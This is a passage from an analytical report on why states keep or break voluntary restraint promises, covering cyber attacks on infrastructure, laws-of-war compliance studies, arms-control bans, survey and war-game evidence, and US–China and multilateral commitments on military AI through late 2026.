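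The list did not create a clear line. It matched the 16 sectors that American policy calls critical, which include farming, manufacturing and commercial buildings as well as power and water. In September 2021, the ransomware gang BlackMatter attacked an Iowa farming cooperative that handles grain and animal feed. The cooperative's negotiators argued that the gang had promised to spare critical infrastructure, and the gang replied that the cooperative did not qualify. A shorter list, such as power and water alone, would have been clearer, but it might have suggested that other targets were acceptable.

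### Why the norm has constrained so little

Cyber attacks do not meet most of the theoretical conditions for restraint without an enforcer. The victim of a blackout notices it at once but may not know whether a fault, a criminal or a state caused it, and public blame has usually come late.

| Attack | Formal blame from Western governments | Whom they blamed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | February 2020 | GRU | Over four years |
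| Kyiv substation, December 2016 | February 2020 | GRU | Over three years |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | February 2018 | Russian military | Under eight months |
| Viasat, February 2022 | May 2022 | Russia | Eleven weeks |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | July 2026 | FSB | Over six months |

The formula from the theory of reciprocity shows what delay does to a promise. Suppose a state cheats once and its rival identifies it only after m further rounds. The punishment then starts later and weighs less in the cheater's decision, so the chance of identification has to be higher:

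q ≥ (1−d)(T−R) / (d^(m+1)(R−P))

With the same payoffs as before and d = 0.9, the required chance of identification is 0.11 with no delay, 0.21 with a delay of six rounds and 0.91 with a delay of 20. With any longer delay, even certain identification is not enough. The length of a round is arbitrary, so these delays cannot be converted into months. Governments often know who attacked them long before they say so, and can retaliate in secret, but secret retaliation does little to warn other states.

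States also disagree about what counts as proof. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* notes that China regularly calls accusations without evidence "irresponsible and unscientific", while the United States had tended to ask others to trust it. Governments withhold evidence partly because publishing it can show an opponent how they found it, although the 2020 indictment showed that they can publish a great deal when they choose to.

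States gain more from cyber attacks on infrastructure than they would from blinding lasers or from destroying a satellite in a test. Malware can disrupt an enemy's communications in the first hours of a war, as in the Viasat attack, and can sit unused for years at little cost. A state that gave up these attacks would lose an option it has already paid for, and it could not confirm that its rivals had done the same without access to their most secret programmes.

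States also have not agreed on how to respond to a breach. After the attack on Poland and other Russian operations, the EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations, and Britain sanctioned 24. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* notes that Centre 16 was not on the EU's list. Few Russian intelligence officers keep money in London or Paris, so sanctions on individuals do little harm to the Russian state. Retaliating in kind would harm Russian civilians and break the norm it was meant to defend. Cyber commands also have no equivalent of the annual reviews where navies can complain about dangerous passes.

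### Does deterrence explain the restraint that exists?

The record looks better when attacks that have not happened are considered. No government has publicly attributed a major blackout in the United States, Russia or China to a foreign cyber attack. Russia did not attack the American grid even while the United States was arming Ukraine. After a power failure in Mumbai in 2020, some Indian officials suspected Chinese hackers, but the national power minister blamed human error. A supporter of the norm could argue that it holds where it matters most, between nuclear powers.

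Deterrence would produce the same pattern among nuclear powers. If governments instead avoided attacks on civilian infrastructure because they thought them wrong, they would also spare countries that cannot hit back. But the confirmed cyber blackouts have all been in Ukraine, and the disputed case is Venezuela. Neither country has nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. Italy and Japan likewise used poison gas in the 1930s against countries with little ability to retaliate. Preparations such as Volt Typhoon also fit deterrence better, because a state that rejected such attacks on principle would have no reason to prepare them.

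Poland complicates this explanation because attackers tried to destroy equipment there even though it belongs to NATO, whose members include three nuclear powers. They may have expected an attack without deaths to bring no military response, and none came. Deterrence seems to discourage attacks that could start a war but leaves room for less serious ones. Counting blackouts also overstates restraint, since the Polish plant kept running partly because its security software worked. According to Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services*, Britain's national cyber agency dealt with more than 200 incidents related to critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that hostile states were linked to about three-quarters of them. The figure does not separate spying from attempted sabotage, so it cannot show how many attacks failed.

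States may also hold back partly because these attacks have little military value in peacetime. The Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 lasted hours, and using malware reveals it to the victim, who can then remove it. A state may prefer to save its access for a war. If so, China's current restraint is weak evidence of how it would act in a crisis over Taiwan, when its reasons for waiting would disappear.

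The norm still has some use. The European Union cited it when it condemned Russia, and Russia denied the attacks instead of defending them. But no government is known to have cancelled a valuable cyber operation because of the norm. Such a decision would be secret, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against this norm than it would be against a norm on, say, building a weapon.

### An incidents-at-sea agreement for cyberspace

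Some officials and scholars have proposed borrowing from the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on naval encounters. Putin suggested such an arrangement to the United States in September 2020, and Western commentators largely dismissed it. Bahney and colleagues argue against the idea, while Alexander Klimburg, director of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace initiative, argues for it in the same publication.

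Klimburg adapts the naval agreement to cyber operations article by article. The ban on aiming guns at passing ships becomes a ban on leaving large encrypted files in a power company's network, because such files have no intelligence value and look like preparation for an attack. The rule against shining searchlights at a ship's bridge becomes one against scanning a network so heavily that its defenders expect an attack. Just as ships must not "embarrass" one another by forcing dangerous manoeuvres, spies should not intrude so deeply into a foreign ministry's network that the ministry has to disconnect from the internet and stops helping citizens in trouble abroad.

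Klimburg also borrows from a 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, which let the two sides designate areas for special caution. In his proposal, these could include nuclear command systems and the main exchange points of the internet. The rules would describe forbidden effects, to avoid arguments over what counts as a cyber weapon. He prefers an agreement among many states to a bilateral one, partly because Putin wanted the status that a deal with Washington would bring.

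Bahney and colleagues reply that cyberspace has no equivalent of the high seas. Every server is in some country's territory and belongs to someone, so an intruder is always trespassing. Hackers who meet inside the same network do not risk a physical collision, as ships do, or display malware to intimidate each other, as a warship might by aiming its guns. Bahney and colleagues think the main problem is that Russia lets criminals and intelligence officers attack other countries with impunity, and that an agreement on safe encounters would not change this. In their view, existing channels are enough for talks about norms and crises.

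Their objection about collisions is convincing, but intrusions such as Volt Typhoon's weaken the claim that cyber operations have no equivalent of aimed guns. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, China wanted the Americans to see that it could hurt them. A ban on placing such malware would address the gap in the 2015 norm more directly than another promise not to cause damage. But China and the United States would have to give up the preparations they value most, and neither could easily check that the other had done so. By contrast, the mock attacks that the Soviet and American navies gave up had brought them little military benefit.

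The annual naval review may be easier to copy than the rules. Klimburg found few if any regular exchanges between the commands that carry out cyber attacks. The United States and Russia set up a cyber hotline in 2013 but used it only once, during the 2016 American election, to little effect. He argues that a hotline between political leaders is futile without regular contact between the officials below them. Regular meetings would let a government raise an intrusion privately before it had enough evidence to accuse anyone in public. But the naval review depended on photographs and ships' logs, and cyber commands would first have to decide how much of their own surveillance to reveal.

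## Comparisons across many agreements, surveys and war games

The norm against cyber attacks on infrastructure is vague, breaches take a long time to trace, and states value these attacks as a weapon. Any of these could explain why the norm has constrained states so little, and a single case can't show which matters most. Some researchers have tried to separate such causes by comparing many wars or agreements. Others use surveys and war games, in which they can change one feature of a crisis and keep the rest the same.

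### Compliance with the laws of war

The most detailed statistics concern the laws of war, the treaties that protect groups such as prisoners and civilians. These treaties are binding, but nobody can reliably enforce them during the fighting, so states may obey them for some of the same reasons they keep voluntary promises. Morrow and Jo (2006), in *Compliance with the Laws of War*, built a data set on the interstate wars of the twentieth century. Each entry describes how one state treated one enemy on one of nine issues, such as poison gas, prisoners or aerial bombing.

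Coders rated how serious and how frequent each state's violations were, and Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, combined these ratings into four levels of compliance. States complied fully in 41 per cent of the 947 cases and committed only minor or infrequent violations in 32 per cent. In 21 per cent they committed major violations without ignoring the rules altogether, and in 6 per cent they effectively ignored them.

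The issue affected compliance most. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians, a gap of about one level on the scale. Aerial bombing ranked fourth of eight issues even though Morrow counts no treaty on it as ever having taken effect, while prisoners of war ranked seventh despite detailed treaties, so legal force does not explain the ranking. Morrow argues that soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, but any armed soldier can shoot a prisoner. When soldiers break the rules on their own, the enemy struggles to tell whether their government ordered it. Such mistakes raise f in the earlier formula, the chance that a rival takes an honest state for a cheat.

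The ranking probably overstates compliance with the ban on gas. Morrow assumed that every state could have made chemical weapons, and counted a state as fully compliant if specialist histories did not mention that it had used them. Many armies that never owned gas therefore count as having obeyed the ban.

Morrow also found that enemies tended to behave alike. The two sides' compliance was at the same level in 580 of 1,066 comparisons and differed by more than one level in only 76. If their conduct were unrelated, roughly a third would match by chance, given the overall share of cases at each level. But two armies may behave alike because they are fighting the same brutal war, not because they are responding to each other. Morrow used a statistical method meant to isolate one side's response to the other, but the ratings cover conduct over a whole war. The data include the date of a state's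 first breach where the coders could find it, but not the full sequence of violations and responses. They also cannot show whether two sides that both complied were deterring each other or would have held back anyway.

Ratification alone made almost no difference to conduct, but when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each side's behaviour followed the other's more closely. This reciprocity was between 28 and 162 per cent stronger than in other cases, depending on the comparison, and full compliance was somewhat more common. A shared treaty seems to have worked mainly by making retaliation more likely. When both sides had ratified, it did not matter whether a violation was legally clear or disputed, but only ten of these violations were disputed, so this is weak evidence against the importance of clear lines.

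Morrow's model predicts that a side close to victory is more likely to commit a late first breach, because it has less retaliation to fear, whereas the theory of reciprocity suggested that late breaches would come mostly from the losing side. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's 2014 book on the same data, reports that the evidence supported this and Morrow's other predictions. Losing states did comply somewhat less overall, so desperation may worsen conduct without often causing a late first breach.

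One example in the book shows how hard it is to isolate a treaty's effect. About 4 per cent of Western prisoners died in German camps during the Second World War, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. The Nazi government also regarded Slavs as racially inferior and planned a war of extermination in the east, which explains the difference at least as well. *A Particular Difference* (2014) reworked Morrow's analysis and two others, and argues that all three left out a more relevant kind of identity, namely whether a European state was fighting a non-European one.

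Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, examined the deliberate killing of civilians in all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not kill fewer civilians than states that hadn't. This was also true of democracies and of wars in which both sides had joined. According to the summary in World Politics (2006), wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and expansive war aims did predict more killing. Valentino, Huth and Croco conclude that states kill civilians when they expect it to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

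These findings conflict with Morrow's less than they seem to. Civilians were the worst protected group in Morrow's data too, and ratification alone did little there either. Civilians cannot retaliate, so reciprocity protects them only if their own army retaliates on their behalf. The clearest difference is that joint ratification helped somewhat in Morrow's data on all issues but not in the study of civilian deaths.

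### Why joining proves so little

Comparing states that join an agreement with states that stay out is misleading if states tend to join agreements they already intended to follow. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want to build a weapon. Five of them join a ban on it, along with 75 of the other 80, and joining changes nobody's plans. The ban looks very effective because only 5 of the 80 members (6 per cent) build the weapon, compared with 15 of the 20 outsiders (75 per cent).

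In the notation used earlier, B₁ is how often members break the rule, and B₀ is how often the same states would have done so without it. If N is the rate among outsiders, then

N − B₁ = (B₀ − B₁) + (N − B₀)

The left side is the gap researchers can observe. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the rule, and the second is selection, the difference that would exist without any rule. In the example, the whole 69-point gap is selection.

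Researchers have studied this problem most closely for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Its members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* summarises 13 statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have built a bomb and most hide their programmes, so classifying a few cases differently can change a result.

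Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce selection bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in each year, and compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In any year, the estimated chance that a state was pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

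This method can match states only on what researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't. CSIS also points out that a country may join sincerely and later have a leader who regrets joining but stays because leaving would attract too much attention. In that case, the treaty would have had a real effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be large to reverse their result. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical estimate so far but doubts that any method can settle the question.

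Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about promises that nobody can enforce, because the treaty may have worked due to its inspections and credible threat of sanctions.

An agreement can still be useful if it only shows what states already intend to do. Kaplow (2015) argues that several such agreements together can reveal what states want, and that this information affects how other states behave. Chilton concludes from Morrow's theory that pressing reluctant countries to ratify makes ratification less informative. On this view, Russia's and China's refusal to join the anti-satellite pledge has some value, because other countries learn from it not to count on Russian or Chinese restraint.

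### Bans that held and bans that failed

Scharre and Lamberth compare 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs, and judge without statistics whether each one restrained states. They explain the results by how much states want a limit and how practical it is. In deciding whether they want a limit, states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Whether a limit is practical depends on how clear it is, whether states can comply and verify that others do, and how many states have to cooperate.

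They conclude that legal status has "little to no bearing" on success. Six of the 44 limits were not legally binding or rested on no explicit agreement, and none of the six failed outright. Five of the six outright failures were binding, and the sixth was a ban on submarines that states never ratified. However, the list probably leaves out many informal failures, because when unwritten restraint breaks down, it looks like ordinary competition and historians may never notice it. Three of the six informal limits are export controls, under which countries agree not to sell certain technologies. Two cover missiles and conventional weapons that many members keep for themselves, and the third covers chemical and biological weapons, which states have already agreed to give up.

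Another informal limit concerned the sawback bayonet, whose serrated edge German troops used to cut wood in the First World War. Reports reached Germany that British and French soldiers were torturing and killing prisoners found with one, and Germany withdrew the bayonet. Germany gave up little, because its soldiers could carry a separate saw. Individual enemy soldiers carried out the punishment without waiting for their governments.

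Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, usually did better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances, such as the limits on submarines and bombing. More complicated rules survived mainly in peacetime agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, where only two governments had to cooperate.

This finding may also reflect selection. Governments considered abolishing submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but several navies wanted to keep them, so they regulated how submarines could attack instead. Governments often settle for a partial rule when a weapon is too useful to ban, so the rule may later collapse because the weapon is valuable rather than because the rule is complicated. The list also counts the bans on weapons on the Moon, in Antarctica and on the seabed as successes, though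 few states had much reason to break them.

### What the public would accept

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers randomly assign the version of a story each person receives. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino used this method in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) to test the nuclear taboo. They asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory, which the United States could destroy with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did.

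These answers suggest that many people avoid nuclear weapons because they see no advantage in using them, rather than because they consider their use unthinkable. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino found that most Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

A survey of the public cannot show what a president would do. Respondents have a few minutes to answer and will not have to live with the result. The researchers also told them the odds of success, which real leaders have to guess. However, fear of public disapproval would not restrain a leader who expects voters to approve of a strike, so the surveys weaken the claim that public revulsion would prevent nuclear use.

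In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied declassified records of 26 war games that American officials and strategists played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Their concerns included uncertainty about the consequences and damage to the country's reputation. The games are only loosely comparable with the surveys, because some 40 years separate the two groups and the games involved different crises. But they suggest that the taboo, or the calculation that resembles it, may be stronger among officials than among voters.

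For *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks on it that did the same damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyber attack than after a conventional attack with the same effects. People apparently see a threshold between kinds of weapons even when the damage is equal, much as Schelling argued they do with nuclear weapons.

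Such a line makes a cyber attack less likely to start a war, but it also reduces the retaliation an attacker can expect. In the earlier formula, a milder response raises P, the attacker's payoff after restraint breaks down, so deterring an attack requires a higher chance of detection. NATO's limited reaction to the attempted sabotage in Poland fits this pattern, although governments had other reasons for caution, such as uncertainty about which Russian agency was responsible.

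The public's response to a rival's breach is harder to study. The Geneva Conventions require a state to treat prisoners humanely even if its enemy does not. Yet according to the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), expectations of mutual restraint remain central to how states, soldiers and societies think about fairness in war. Michael Horowitz tested a related idea in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Americans became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They also became much more willing to use them to protect American troops.

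The result supports reciprocity as an explanation of restraint, but Horowitz's survey differs from real agreements in two ways. First, the rivals in the survey had made no promise that they could break. An actual breach might anger people more, or it might lead them to defend the rule, as some governments did after Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test. Second, the respondents knew what the rival was doing, while governments often don't. Officials who merely suspect that a rival is cheating may abandon a limit that the public would have kept.

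### Officers and war games

Surveys of officers better reflect the views of the people who would use such weapons. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, reported in 2023 on a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. How much they trusted and supported AI-enabled weapons depended partly on how much control humans kept, but some officers supported weapons they did not fully trust, possibly because they feared falling behind a rival. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt (2020) surveyed Australian officer cadets, who also preferred systems under human supervision.

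Officers can accurately report what would make them hesitate to use a weapon, but they do not decide whether their country buys it. Their opinions may also change after their service has trained with the weapon for years. Legro showed that the British air force's belief in bombing came before the evidence. An attitude survey in the 1920s would have recorded that belief without showing that it was wrong.

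War games add an opponent who reacts. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), groups of military officers responded to an enemy that shot down one of their aircraft, and they escalated less when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a crew. Similarly, the United States protested but did not use force after a Russian fighter brought down its drone over the Black Sea in 2023. Like the public's mild reaction to cyber attacks, this restraint makes a clash less likely to escalate, but it may tempt rivals to attack drones more often.

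RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game in which the United States and its allies confronted China, with many autonomous systems on both sides. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues reported that the speed of these systems led to escalation the players had not intended. They also thought machines would be worse than people at recognising signals meant to calm a crisis. The game is useful evidence that unintended escalation can happen this way, but it can't show how often, because it used a single scenario and the designers decided how the machines behaved.

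In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported a larger experiment, in which 580 players worked in teams to manage a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team had a secret cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerability led some to hand launch authority to lower-level commanders or to automate decisions. The more serious danger came from teams that trusted their own cyber weapons too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

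In this game, the players valued the secret cyber weapon enough to use it in a crisis, which fits the pessimistic view of the 2015 cyber norm. But players know that nobody will die, and they have no allies to placate, no careers to protect and no future relationship with the other team. They may therefore give the next round a much lower weight d than states do in real life. Games are better for studying how people might misunderstand each other than for measuring how long they would keep a promise.

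### The cases side by side

The table below scores 13 promises from the earlier sections. Military value means the value to the state with the most to gain from a breach. A working channel is a regular forum where rivals can raise complaints. "Held" means that the rivals kept the promise, whether or not the promise was the reason.

| Promise | Clear line | Observability | Military value | Reciprocity | Working channel | Main rivals joined | Outcome |
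|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules, 1936 | Partly | Medium | High | Weak | No | Yes | Collapsed within weeks of war |
| Pledge on bombing cities, 1939 | No | High | High | Strong | No | Yes | Collapsed within a year |
| Ban on gas, Britain and Germany | Yes | High | Low | Strong | No | Yes | Held |
| Nuclear test halt, 1958 | Yes | High | High | Strong | Treaty talks only | Yes, except France | Collapsed in 1961 |
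| US–Soviet incidents at sea, 1972 | Partly | High | Low | Strong | Yes | Yes | Mostly held |
| Anti-satellite test halt, 1983–88 | Yes | High | High | Strong | Occasional talks | No; Congress bound the US | Held |
| Short-range nuclear pledges, 1991 | Partly | Low | Medium | Medium | Weak | Yes | Partly kept |
| Nuclear test halts since the 1990s | Yes | High, except tiny tests | Medium | Strong | Weak | Yes | Held among the major powers |
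| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Partly | Low | Low | Weak | Weak | Yes | Held |
| US–China encounter rules, 2014 | Partly | High | Medium | Weak | Interrupted | Yes | Often broken, better since 2023 |
| Cyber norm on infrastructure, 2015 | No | Low | High | Weak | Weak | Yes | Repeatedly broken |
| US–China promise on commercial spying, 2015 | No | Low | High | Medium | Weak | Yes | Kept briefly |
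| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Yes | High | Low | Weak | Weak | No | No reported breach |

Military value is the factor that best matches the outcomes. All four promises about activities of low value held, while five of the six about activities of high value collapsed or were soon broken. The exception is the anti-satellite halt of the 1980s, when Congress stopped the US Air Force from testing a weapon it wanted. But the value ratings partly depend on hindsight, because a weapon that armies never used is easy to describe as unimportant. British planners saw some use for gas in 1944, so another scorer might rate its value as medium.

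Promises with clear lines also succeeded more often. Of the five scored as fully clear in the table, only the 1958 nuclear test halt collapsed. All three promises without a clear line failed, but they also concerned high-value activities, so either feature could explain the failures. The two features are connected, because a government that values a weapon has a reason to ask for exceptions, which make the line less clear.

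Some norms failed even though rivals could easily see the breaches, as with city bombing, the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 and the dangerous Chinese intercepts. The laser ban has held even though outsiders would struggle to prove a breach, but the banned weapons had little military value. Membership does not distinguish the successes from the failures either, because the main rivals joined nearly every agreement that failed. The only two promises that some main rivals did not join were about anti-satellite weapons, and no breach of either was reported.

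The effect of a working channel is the hardest to measure. Only the 1972 naval agreement had a regular and lasting one, but it also covered manoeuvres of little military value between two navies that both feared an accident. The American and Chinese rules differ from it in all these respects, so comparing the two cannot show how much the annual review contributed.

Six features with two possible values each would give 64 combinations, far more than 13 cases can cover. The most informative case would be a clear, visible promise, with strong reciprocity, about something that a state badly wanted and no domestic law forbade. The 1958 nuclear test halt comes closest, and it lasted less than three years.

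## What states have promised about military AI, and what they have done since

States made their first joint promises about military AI in 2019, so the record is too short to score them like the 13 promises in the table above. Military AI ranges from software that sorts intelligence reports to drones that pick their own targets. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone switches it on. Almost all the promises are political commitments, and most concern human control, the requirement that a person, not software alone, makes a given military decision.

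### Principles, declarations and summits

In November 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers, adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They agreed that the laws of war apply in full to such weapons and that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". The United States, Russia and China all accepted this, and no later promise about how armed forces will use AI has had the support of all three. But a state can honour the principle without anyone approving each target, because a commander who launches a drone and lets it find and attack targets for an hour is still responsible for it.

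The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China, Russia and India had not. Under the declaration, states should review AI weapons for compliance with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and test systems throughout their working lives. They should also train staff not to trust a machine's output too readily, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration bans no weapons and does not define how much human control is enough. The February version also included a promise to keep human control over all actions critical to using nuclear weapons, but Washington dropped it from the version that other states joined in November.

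The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At The Hague in February 2023, governments issued a Call to Action that stressed responsible use and invited states to write national policies. In Seoul in September 2024, they agreed on a more concrete Blueprint for Action, which brought back the line on human control of nuclear decisions. The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced Pathways to Action.

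The table shows which of the three largest military powers joined each promise.

| Promise | Date | States | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons | November 2019 | All parties to the weapons convention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
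| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear use | November 2024 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Not a party |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 | No | No | No |
| Shenzhen understanding | November 2026 | 2 | Yes | Not confirmed | Not a party |

Sources disagree about whether China supported the 2023 document from The Hague. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore research institute, lists China as a supporter of that document but not the 2024 one. A Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), does not list China as a supporter of either. News reports from February 2023 named China as a supporter, so RSIS is probably right.

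Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed at first. They committed to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, robust testing and the sharing of information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". That condition lets each government decide what to disclose to its rivals. By late February, RSIS counted 40 signatories, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the ministry's list.

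Delegates gave Reuters two reasons for the low number of signatories. Some governments hesitated to sign anything jointly while relations between the United States and Europe were tense. Others were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, according to Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries don't.

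The number of signatures, which RSIS uses to measure how far states support limits on military AI, reflects that support only in part. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand were among the governments that pushed hardest for a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2026, and they are not on the Spanish list either. The absence of both Washington and Beijing is more telling, because at least one of them had backed each of the earlier summit documents.

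### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment in their own accounts of the meeting, but they didn't sign a text, describe how either side would check on the other or define what a human has to control. The commitment doesn't clearly rule out a president ordering a launch because software has wrongly reported incoming missiles, since a human would still be making the decision.

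The Lima statement changed little for the United States. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is broader because it also covers the information on which the president acts. Britain and France also made similar commitments in 2022.

In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments. Six months later, China publicly accepted the core of them. But nobody has reported that China was planning to let software launch nuclear weapons, so the promise may not have required it to change its plans.

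The nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept this principle in other forums. According to RSIS, every one of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. The A Coruña document also omits human control over nuclear use, although an expert commission set up through the summits had recommended a binding agreement on it. RSIS says this is because nuclear powers don't want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That can't be the whole explanation, since the United States, Britain and France had all accepted a non-binding line on the subject in Seoul. They seem willing to state the principle themselves but not to let other states make it an obligation.

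### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. According to The Next Web, the two sides discussed autonomous weapons only in outline at the May summit in Beijing and signed no text.

During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The memorandum is a confidence-building measure for military crises in general, and neither side described it as an agreement about AI.

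The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had agreed to the incident channel, an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents, before China publicly confirmed it. On 24 September, the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman, asked to confirm the agreement, had referred the reporter to other departments. Two days later, China included the channel in its official list of results.

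*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the different words the two governments used for the same commitments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue that would meet again "by November", and China announced an AI dialogue that would meet "in November". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. In a statement on China Military Online, China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American term but did not adopt it. The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean the same systems, but they would need a shared definition to agree on what counts as an incident.

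The United States and China have not published a threshold for alerts through their AI channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said the channel was meant to give prompt warning of serious incidents involving either side's models. That could cover an AI system that escapes its developers' control, but it is unclear whether it also covers a military drone that attacks the wrong ship. The first session of the dialogue took place in September as part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first in this format, though the Biden administration had held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. Because the dialogue is part of the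 trade talks, mainly economic officials run it, whereas admirals run the annual naval reviews.

On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he described the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

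Those are very different promises. If a human had to take part in any military decision that AI makes, many drones now used in Ukraine would violate the promise. If the promise covers only the launch of major operations, it probably rules out nothing that any army does today, because presidents and generals already decide when to start a campaign. Software could still choose every target once the campaign began. "Major" is also a matter of degree, as were the limits on bombing cities that collapsed in 1940, and neither side has explained where the threshold lies.

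China described the meeting differently. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that "AI always remains under human control". He was speaking about AI in general and what the countries should do, and the Chinese account does not mention military decisions or an agreement on them. China may accept Bessent's description but prefer not to publicise it, as it first did with the hotline. Or Bessent, who runs the Treasury and not the armed forces, may have presented a general remark as a military commitment. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

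It is also unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But neither his account of the summit nor the Chinese one mentions a session of the dialogue. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives them another chance to put something in writing.

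### Geneva: an instrument by 2028, of a kind still to be decided

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block any proposal. In November 2026, they held a week-long review conference in Geneva.

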